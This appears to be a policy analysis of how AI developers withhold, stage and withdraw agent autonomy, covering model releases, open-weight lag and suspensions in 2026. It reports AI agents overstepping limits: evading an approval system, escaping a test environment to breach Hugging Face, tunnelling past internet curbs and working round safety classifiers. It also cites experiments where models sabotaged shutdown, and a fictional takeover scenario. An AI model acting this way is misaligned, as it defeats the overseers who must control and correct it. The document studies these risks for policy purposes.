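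Publishing a model's weights removes every limit that depends on the developer's own servers or software, such as a classifier or a default setting. Limits that come from the model's training, such as a habit of asking before acting, take more effort to remove. Anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies as they liked, and nobody could recall them later. But the largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, which limits who can run them. Open models also generally lag behind the best closed ones, so publication often releases autonomy that people could already buy.

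Someone who stole a leading model would have a strong reason to keep it secret, so the theft might affect only one group's agents. That group could run them without any of the developer's external safeguards, and outsiders might not learn of the theft for months. It would become a general release only if the thief published or sold the weights.

In 2026, agents also exceeded their permissions on several occasions without anyone having decided to release them.

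### When is a release likely to be sudden?

A sudden release is most likely if one decision-maker can lift the limit alone and many users share the default that imposes it. Those users must also be able to use the added autonomy without building or learning anything, and many of them must have been waiting for it with no way around the limit.

The change to Claude Code clearly met the first two conditions, and it met the third for anyone who already gave the agent long tasks. It largely failed the fourth, because users impatient with approval prompts could turn them off at any time, and a great many had. OpenClaw had plenty of people waiting, but each had to set it up.

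The fourth condition is hard to meet whenever users control the restraint, because the heaviest users will probably have bypassed the restraint already. Demand can only build up behind a limit that users can't remove, such as a function that the developer blocks on its own servers or a model that it hasn't released. The developer can lift such a limit for everyone in a day, but it can also lift it for a few customers at a time.

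## What changes when many parties control release and each grants only part?

At least six kinds of party limit agents' autonomy: developers, customers' administrators, users, governments, publishers of open weights, and the cloud providers that resell a model and decide which of its features to offer. Each controls only its own limits, whereas the pause argument is about a single restraint that one authority can end on a single day.

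Several of these limits usually apply to the same agent, and the tightest one determines how much it can do alone. But a user can often switch to another agent with different limits. Call each way of getting an agent a route *r*, and let ℓᵢ be the limit that party *i* sets on that route. The most autonomy available to the user is then

$$P = \max_{r}\,\min_{i \in r} \ell_i$$

Suppose an employer's agent could work alone for 8 hours and its developer allows that, but the administrator has capped it at 1 hour. An employee also has an open model on her own computer that can work alone for 3 hours. If the administrator lifts the cap, the autonomy available to her rises eightfold for work that has to stay on the employer's systems, where the open model doesn't help. For work she can take home, it rises less than threefold because she already has 3 hours.

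Having many parties smooths the change. Administrators decide on different days, so total use rises gradually, and people who find the limits too tight abandon them early, as many Claude Code users did when they bypassed approvals. But nobody can keep the limits in place or choose how fast they loosen. A developer that wants to loosen its agents' limits over two years can't stop a competitor from doing it in a week. Stein-Perlman's advice to raise a ceiling gradually after a pause assumes that somebody controls the ceiling.

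### How long can one developer hold out?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day in that period, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag is six months.

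Both figures may be too low. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, that found Chinese models four to six months behind American ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Chinese labs may be training towards the published questions, perhaps unintentionally. Private tests are probably the better guide to unattended work, where an agent meets problems it wasn't prepared for.

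Estimates for cyber tasks fall in between. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese lab Zhipu, trailed the frontier by four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Open models are also a real alternative for some work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that have driven Anthropic's rapid growth.

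Once an open model matches a withheld one, users can get the same autonomy elsewhere. The lag therefore also limits how large a jump one developer can cause. If open models are *g* months behind and time horizons double every *a* months, the most that a user who is free to switch can gain when the developer lifts its limit is a factor of

$$2^{g/a}$$

At METR's doubling time of 131 days (about 4.3 months), a four-month lag allows a jump of about 1.9 times, a six-month lag 2.6 times and a ten-month lag 5 times. These figures hold only if open models lag as far behind on long tasks as on Epoch's index, which the private tests give some reason to doubt.

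Using these lags to predict how long withholding can last has another problem. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the usual figures measure how long ago the frontier reached the followers' present level. A developer withholding a model needs to know how long followers will take to reach today's frontier. These two periods are equal only if progress is steady and both sides keep the same pace.

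The average past gap between leading models and their followers doesn't reveal how long an unusually large advance will take to match. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put Chinese models about six and a half months behind on average, but still expected China to match Mythos only "within months". ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* cites a think-tank estimate that China will match it in February 2027. If that is right, followers will have needed ten months, because Mythos was an unusually large advance.

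Closed rivals can act much sooner than open ones. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its API on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. AISI doesn't claim that the two were equally capable, but that gap is much shorter than the four-month lag of open models. The open-model lag matters most when all the leading closed developers hold back together, perhaps because a government makes them.

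Governments can also lengthen the lag. Since 19 November, a US rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's AI computing, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if the company loses all access to overseas computing.

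Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could grow to nine months, which would raise the largest possible jump to about 4.3 times. These forecasts assume that the chip rule holds, and Chinese labs may still find middlemen or get more out of domestic chips. If the rule does hold, it will make it easier for American developers to accumulate withheld autonomy.

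### Would longer delays slow Chinese developers too?

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk considered what would happen if American labs kept building models but waited longer to release each one publicly. It concluded that this would probably preserve the true American lead, and might widen it, because Chinese labs would have less to learn from.

The argument depends on how much Chinese labs now learn from American ones. ChinaTalk puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind. Epoch AI found a similar average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. America's top labs have about 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a think-tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a better one, closes about half of that lead. ChinaTalk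 prefers the wider term "drafting", from cycling, because followers also copy proven methods, buy the same training data later at a lower price, and sometimes steal secrets. It thinks Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting.

ChinaTalk would add about two months to the current lead because American labs use their best models internally before selling them. That would put Chinese labs nine months behind American companies' internal models and seven months behind the models on sale. If American labs delayed every release by another six months, the models on sale would be eight months older than the internal ones.

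If Chinese labs keep their old pace, they end up only one month behind American labs' public models, and users willing to switch lose very little from the delay. If Chinese labs lose the full six months of drafting, they fall 15 months behind the American internal models and stay seven months behind the public ones. ChinaTalk expects something close to the second outcome.

That should reassure people who fear losing the lead, but it makes an overhang more likely. The delay works only if the followers slow down. If they do, fewer users have an alternative while American companies accumulate capabilities they haven't released. ChinaTalk itself says that holding back releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities.

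Its estimate of drafting is uncertain because direct evidence is scarce. It also assumes that most drafting depends on public release. Theft, research gossip and published methods don't, so a delay would remove only part of the benefit. People also get around access restrictions. A grey market of resellers already offers Claude in China through overseas proxies, and some of them sell users' conversations as training data. Anthropic says that its newest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If those defences keep working, there will be less drafting for a delay to prevent.

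The expectation that followers would slow down rather than overtake the leaders is sounder. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for labs with less computing power to compete: innovate faster, replicate the leaders' innovations, or use the leaders' models. Only faster innovation could put them ahead, and ChinaTalk sees little reason to expect labs with fewer chips to find more innovations than labs with many.

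### Rivals that watch each other

A lead helps a developer hold back only if it feels large enough. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China affects the debate more than benchmarks do.

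If so, a frightening headline could end a period of restraint, and every American developer would read it on the same morning. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 could have been such a headline. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the model came out on 16 July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of front-end coding, and "reset the AI race overnight". There is no good evidence that it led any American company to loosen its agents' limits, but it shows how quickly the perceived lead can shrink. Even Moonshot staged the release, however, and planned to publish the weights eleven days later.

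Governments don't restrain everyone equally either. The White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Beijing could delay some of those open models. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out how to approve them. If Beijing did the same with China's first Mythos-level model, the open alternative would arrive later and American developers could withhold autonomy for longer. Washington and Beijing would then each have the power to end the wait, and no reason to choose the same date.

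### How Anthropic released Mythos in parts

A developer can divide a release by who gets access, which actions the agent may take, and how closely people must oversee it. Anthropic used the first two for Mythos.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff | An early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview, to find and fix security flaws |
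| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | The general public | Fable 5, which passes high-risk requests to an older model |
| 9 June | Trusted partners | Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted in some fields |
| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify | The newest models, in three tiers of access |

The February date comes from AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model had to pass a new 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use as an agent. In a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic explains that the model then proved so reliable that staff often gave it wider powers than earlier models and checked on it less. Anthropic also describes rare cases in which the model took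 reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Staff were therefore giving the model more autonomy than its predecessors had, while outsiders had no access.

The partner programme, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 7 April as Project Glasswing, gave access to companies that maintain important software. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it was meant to let defenders get ahead before less careful developers had equivalent models. Anthropic could choose when to start the programme, but the length of the head start would therefore depend largely on its rivals. By the time of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

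With the June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also divided access by type of action. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to an Opus model, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted users. Anthropic's joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 likewise applies Mythos 5's results on resisting attacks to Fable 5 "by extension".

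About four months after Mythos's internal release, AI Futures Notes still counted it as withheld from the public, although Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. Whether Mythos had been released by then depends on what a user wanted it for. People who wanted help with long programming tasks had received most of what the model offered, but people who wanted it to search for security flaws had not.

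None of these stages determined how often a person had to approve the agent's work. For Fable in Claude Code, that depended on the customer's settings. Oversight and limits on actions also rely partly on the model's behaviour. In its card for the 5.1 versions, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Restrictions on who has access don't depend on the model's behaviour, but people get around them through resold and shared accounts.

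OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way in September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards over time.

### When the last restriction is the one that matters

A staged release makes the change gradual only if each stage lets people do something they couldn't do before. If several limits apply and the parties remove the loosest ones first, people can't do anything new until the last limit is removed, and the whole change then happens at once.

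Access was the main limit on using Mythos for ordinary long tasks. On 9 June, it widened from about 200 organisations to anyone who could pay, and the new safeguards barely affected those tasks. Nearly everyone with access got it that day. But the increase in autonomy was probably modest. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about 1.7 times in the fifteen weeks between internal use and public release, and the public already had part of that gain from GPT-5.5.

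In security research, by contrast, the safeguards were the tightest limit. Anthropic admits people to the less restricted tiers as they qualify, so it releases that part of the withheld autonomy gradually. If Anthropic removed the safeguards for everyone, or a rival offered an equally capable model without them, the change would come in a day.

Inside companies, an administrator often controls the last limit on an agent. Suppose 1,000 administrators, each with the same number of users, lift a limit on dates they choose independently over a year. About three of them act on a typical day, and nobody outside would notice. If 600 of them are instead waiting for the same regulator to approve the agent, 60% of users gain the new autonomy when the approval comes. Many parties produce a gradual release only if they decide independently, and a common supplier, law or default setting can make them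 act at the same time.

Early stages can also mislead the people who run them. If an administrator widens an agent's permissions for a pilot group and nothing changes, the agent may already be doing all it can, or another limit may still be holding it back. If there is another limit, the pilot is a poor guide to what will happen when that limit is removed. Glasswing had a similar weakness as a rehearsal, because it showed how security teams used Mythos on their own code but couldn't show what the public would do with it in everyday work.

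## How far can autonomy be taken back once it has been granted?

The fourth premise, that a jump is worse than a steady rise, assumes that the jump lasts. If a developer can easily undo a release, a sudden release is closer to a trial. People see what goes wrong and withdraw the autonomy, which limits the harm to what happened before then.

Taking autonomy back can mean reversing four things. Suppose a company lets an agent answer customers' email without approval. The company can withdraw that permission by changing a setting, much as a Claude Code user can leave auto mode. The model's developer can withdraw access to the model, which affects everyone who uses it at once. Neither step undoes an action the agent has already taken, such as promising a refund to the wrong person, or ends the company's reliance on the agent if the staff who used to answer the email have moved to other jobs.

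Developers withdrew access and permissions several times in 2026. These cases are also the closest we have to direct evidence on catch-up, because they show whether capability returned at a higher level after developers restrained it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on public sale, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

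The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

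Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government has not given its side in any detail. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for halting machines and AI systems, notes that the government has not published the directive or stated its legal basis. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not follow a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

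The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. The model was unchanged, but it now had a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time and also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June.

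Subscribers also got slightly worse terms. At launch, paid plans had included Fable 5 until 22 June, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026). When it came back, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and after that they had to buy usage credits.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI withdrew autonomy from models that its own staff and researchers were using. In July, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after the model got around an approval system through steps that each looked acceptable. IT Brief New Zealand reports that, on another occasion, the model tried to clear some stuck processes with a command that would have killed every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

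OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions, then let a limited group use the model again. It deliberately made the new controls conservative, and later loosened them so that they interrupted less. OpenAI thus restored the permission gradually, starting below its old level.

A larger pause followed a July test of cyber capabilities in which about 700 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and then decided one workload at a time what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

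Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would keep its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Product work and most other research continued throughout the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls would add about 20% to the computing cost of some parts of training, which would, if anything, make catching up slower.

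The September pause began with a training run in which an agent had to identify a person from clues, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world, and used it to pass questions to a public chatbot. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, but Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's report, gives 20 September.

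The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it should stop. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reported the decision on 26 September in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer.

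Before resuming training and internal use on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It barred internet access during training. It also abandoned the model involved in the incident, even though the training process had already penalised the behaviour. The fixes may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

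OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers had never received the model, so OpenAI took nothing away from them, and they kept GPT-6 Astra.

### Did capability catch up?

| What stopped | For how long | What came back |
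|---|---|---|
| Public access to Fable 5 | 19 days | The same model with a stricter classifier |
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-task model | Until OpenAI had rebuilt its monitoring | Limited use under tight controls, which OpenAI later loosened |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Two weeks | Training with more monitoring and isolation |
| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | About six days from the announcement | Both, with internet access barred in training and one model abandoned |

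The withdrawn capability itself did not come back at a higher level in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence against catch-up because the restraints were so short. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons grow by about 3% in six days and 8% in two weeks, so even full and immediate catch-up would have been too small to notice. The Fable order also restricted access but not training, so any progress during those 19 days would have shown up in a later model.

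GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, soon after the August pause, and was much stronger than its predecessor on some tests. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of its training came before the pause.

The cases are more informative about how restraints end. Each time, the developer kept part of the restraint or added a new one, which fits Heninger's suggestion that bans are rarely lifted completely. But these restraints all began with a particular failure, and the developer could point to a particular fix. If a restraint ends because a court strikes it down or a rival has pulled ahead, the developer may not add any new safeguard.

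Of these cases, GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to produce a jump in autonomy. If OpenAI fixes the problem in a later model, customers will move from GPT-6 Astra to that model without having used GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that strays beyond its instructions has less latent autonomy than its test scores suggest, so some of the autonomy OpenAI withheld was never usable.

### What nobody can call back

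Nobody can recall published weights, and rivals keep what they have learned from a model after access to it is suspended. Three days of public access to Fable 5 was long enough for a competitor to collect some of its answers for training, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

The effects of an agent's actions can be permanent too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Claude lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The newspaper could have switched Claude off at any time, but doing so would not have recovered the console.

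The 0.8% of actions that looked irreversible in Anthropic's API sample still come to about 8,000 tool calls, and long tasks involve many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one in a 100-call task would be

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%$$

The calls are not really independent, because an agent that sends email makes many irreversible ones, while an agent that edits files under version control makes hardly any. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, since people usually want the email sent. But the 0.8% figure comes from agents working under the restraints of early 2026, and looser limits might raise it.

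How much permanent damage a bad release does depends on how long it runs. If agents cause *n* irreversible harms an hour, and people take *D* hours to notice the problem and *S* hours to stop it, the total is

$$n(D + S)$$

Developers tend to advertise a small *S*, but in the 2026 incidents *D* was often much larger. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI disclosed the summer incidents on government websites only in late September.

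A sudden release raises *n* from the first day. Whether this increases the harm done before anyone notices a problem depends on how the problem is found. If a scheduled review finds it after a week, ten times as many agents do ten times the harm in that week. If people notice only once 20 customers have complained, the larger release reaches 20 complaints sooner, after about the same amount of harm as a smaller one. Either way, more agents do more harm while someone is trying to stop them, so a large release needs a faster and better-tested way to stop them than a small one does.

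### Why a stop may fail

An agent can act only through its scaffold, which Perez points out is conventional software. People can therefore halt the agent by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. He distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away some of its tools or permissions.

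An agent's autonomy can be taken back if one person controls every credential. But the agent's work may be spread over a developer's model, a customer's software and several cloud services, and stopping one of these can leave the others running. The people who control these parts may also know different things about what the agent is doing.

Users can also access agents in several ways, so opening one is enough for a release to take effect, while a full recall has to close them all. When Fable 5 was suspended, its users still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so they lost only what Fable 5 offered beyond the next best model. This made the suspension less disruptive but also less effective as a restraint.

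The agent may also resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, than when it came from the user.

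These were artificial dilemmas, and Perez does not treat them as evidence that such behaviour is common. In a benchmark of realistic and harmless scenarios, models misbehaved to avoid shutdown in about 16% of cases, one of the lowest rates for any motive tested. A more common failure was drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it oversteps its limits. One simple monitor caught about 95% of these violations, on average three or four steps before they happened.

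Agents can also obey too readily. In another case Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. So a good stop mechanism has to check who is giving the order, which takes time, and still work quickly in an emergency.

Attempts to take autonomy back can fail even when the agent doesn't resist. In OpenAI's September incident, the automatic stop failed and staff were confused about the rule. Over the next few years, ordinary failures like these will probably be more common than resistance from agents, and companies can practise for them.

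### Who has the authority?

Perez had two language models from different laboratories separately classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked anyone with clear legal authority to intervene, though someone was able to. Cases involving vehicles, robots and other systems that act on their own mostly lacked the technical means.

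The 80% figure probably overstates how hard AI is to stop. The database mainly records harm that has already happened, so it leaves out most cases where someone intervened in time. Many of the incidents also have little to do with agents, and stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

The legal gap is easier to establish. Perez examined 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains when operation may resume. According to Perez, no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a system already running. That is why the government used export controls against Fable 5 and could only ask OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which OpenAI did under protest.

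Export controls are an imprecise way to take back autonomy because they regulate who may have a technology, not what it may do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If developers adopt these checks, the next order of this kind might affect fewer people, but it would still do nothing about a dangerous agent used by Americans.

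The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and requiring organisations that use them to suspend use if they see certain risks. Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents may not count as high-risk. They argue that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and stable risks, and divides responsibility among companies that each see only part of what an agent does. Regulators who check only intermittently would find it hard to step in while an agent is acting. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

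Perez proposes that the law require a working stop at each place where someone could halt an agent, give a public authority emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure, and let regulators see the evidence. He also proposes backup systems that don't depend on AI, in case a stop fails. These measures would make withdrawing autonomy more dependable, but they would also make it easier for one authority to stop many agents at once and, unless it staged their return, to release them all on the same day.

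### Reliance

The Fable suspension caused little disruption, partly because it came after only three days, when hardly any customer could have reorganised its work around the model. Anthropic's other models also stayed available. The same order a year later, covering every Claude model, would have been much more disruptive. In a notice published alongside its June statement, Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services would provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries.

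A firm that gives an agent its routine work but keeps the same staff can return the work to them in a day or so. If it has moved half the team elsewhere, it has to recruit or retrain people before it can switch the agent off. The people who remain may also be less able to take over. Perez cites research on human oversight which found that people's attention fades when they monitor a process that rarely needs them.

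He describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. A company whose agents handle payroll or customer accounts might need a similar procedure, with someone ready to take over each task before the agent stops. Few laws would require such a procedure, and a sudden order like the one in June would leave no time to write one.

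Developers also come to rely on their agents' autonomy for revenue and research. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Developers therefore have a reason to call a problem minor, or to fix it without switching anything off.

There is little direct evidence on how fast reliance grows, because no developer has yet withdrawn a widely used agent that customers had depended on for a year or more. But reliance probably depends more on how long people have had an agent than on how suddenly they got it. A jump in autonomy that causes obvious trouble in its first week may be easier to reverse than a gradual rise whose problems appear only after firms have reorganised around it. Firms could measure their reliance by working without the agent for a day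 every few months and recording which tasks nobody could do.

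## Does withholding autonomy make the eventual release safer or more dangerous?

The fourth premise is that a jump in autonomy does more harm than a steady rise to the same level. Withholding autonomy makes the eventual step larger, but it also gives people time to prepare. Whether the release is safer depends on how they use that time and on what the developer does with its unreleased agents.

### The case against delay

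In mid-2026, AI Futures Notes argued against delaying public release. It focuses mainly on two disasters, in which an AI takes control of the world either to pursue goals that no human has or on behalf of a small group. In either case, the decisive events could happen inside a company before any release.

Suppose a company's staff use a model for AI research. It helps them build a stronger model, which helps build the next, until one is able to take over. That model might take over only after its public release, but its goals would come from the research that produced it. Inspecting it before release may be too late, because it might fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Competition would also put pressure on the company to release such a useful model.

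The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast. In late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds a successor with the wrong goals. By December, company and government leaders defer to that successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after blocking a release could have prevented it. The story shows how the danger could come from internal use, but it isn't evidence that it will. The scenario depends on companies handing over nearly all of their research to AI before anyone notices that something is wrong.

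Delay also gives the public less time to understand new capabilities and respond to them, and it concentrates power among the few who can use the best models. Outside researchers can't study those models or use them for safety work. According to the post, giving access only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, loses most of the benefits of a wider release. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

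The post concedes that delay probably reduces deliberate misuse in the short term, and that its effect over one to five years is unclear because wide release also helps defenders and teaches people about the risks. In the longer term, the post argues, delay is probably harmful. The balance may differ by field. Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but refusing dangerous biology requests hinders defenders less than refusing dangerous cyber requests does.

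A developer could instead keep its public releases permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The post accepts that this might be the best protection against misuse, but it would cost a lot of revenue and require unusual discipline. If that discipline failed, the public would suddenly get much stronger models without having used the ones in between. This is the overhang argument applied to release, and it means the benefit of withholding depends on whether the developer can keep it up.

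The post also concedes that public release speeds up rivals, who can use the model in their research or train on its outputs. It calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, but its guess is that the benefits are greater. A developer might reduce the problem by blocking use of the model for AI research while allowing other uses.

Anthropic tried something like that with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the company secretly downgraded certain requests. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how it abandoned the policy a day after launch, when researchers and developers accused it of sabotage. An open restriction would be easier to defend, but it could still obstruct outside safety researchers, whose work is one of the main reasons for releasing a model.

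The post concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, though it is "far from confident" that policies that delay release do more harm than good. For models that can automate most AI research, the post would have companies release each model to the public before their own researchers can use it to build the next one, which is the reverse of the usual order.

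Some laws could widen the gap between what a developer's staff and the public can use. California's SB 53 requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report before they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from January 2027. The effect is small if the report takes a few days, but the gap grows if it takes months and the company uses the model internally throughout.

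These arguments count more strongly against withholding a model than against withholding autonomy. Outsiders can still use and study an agent that has to stop for approval, so the later release of more autonomy may surprise them less. This protection disappears if the developer exempts its own staff from the limits, or gives a stronger model wide powers before anyone outside can examine it.

### What people can do with the time

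The best argument for withholding autonomy is that people can use the delay to fix problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this has become true since 2023. When campaigners called for a pause that year, he saw little that researchers could have done with the time, because models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He thinks current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

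His argument supports withholding autonomy more than it supports not building the agents, because researchers need the models to study them. But tests in a closed environment have diminishing returns because they leave out the public's mistakes and unusual requests.

Defenders have a more definite task, which is to repair software vulnerabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos exposed thousands of vulnerabilities in common software, none of which had an existing fix. Attackers can't use the vulnerabilities that engineers repair before a wider release, so in this case the delay permanently reduces the harm from a jump.

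However, the delay has to be long enough for the repairs. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its security researcher Logan Graham told Axios that other companies would have similarly capable models in six to 18 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which may have been comparable, followed about two weeks later, so defenders probably had a head start of less than six months. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and users have to install it.

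Governments and companies could also use a delay to build oversight, but they have less of a deadline than someone patching software and may let the time pass. The European Union has already postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. If developers withhold autonomy without a list of what needs to be finished in the meantime, society could end up no better prepared while the potential for autonomy keeps growing.

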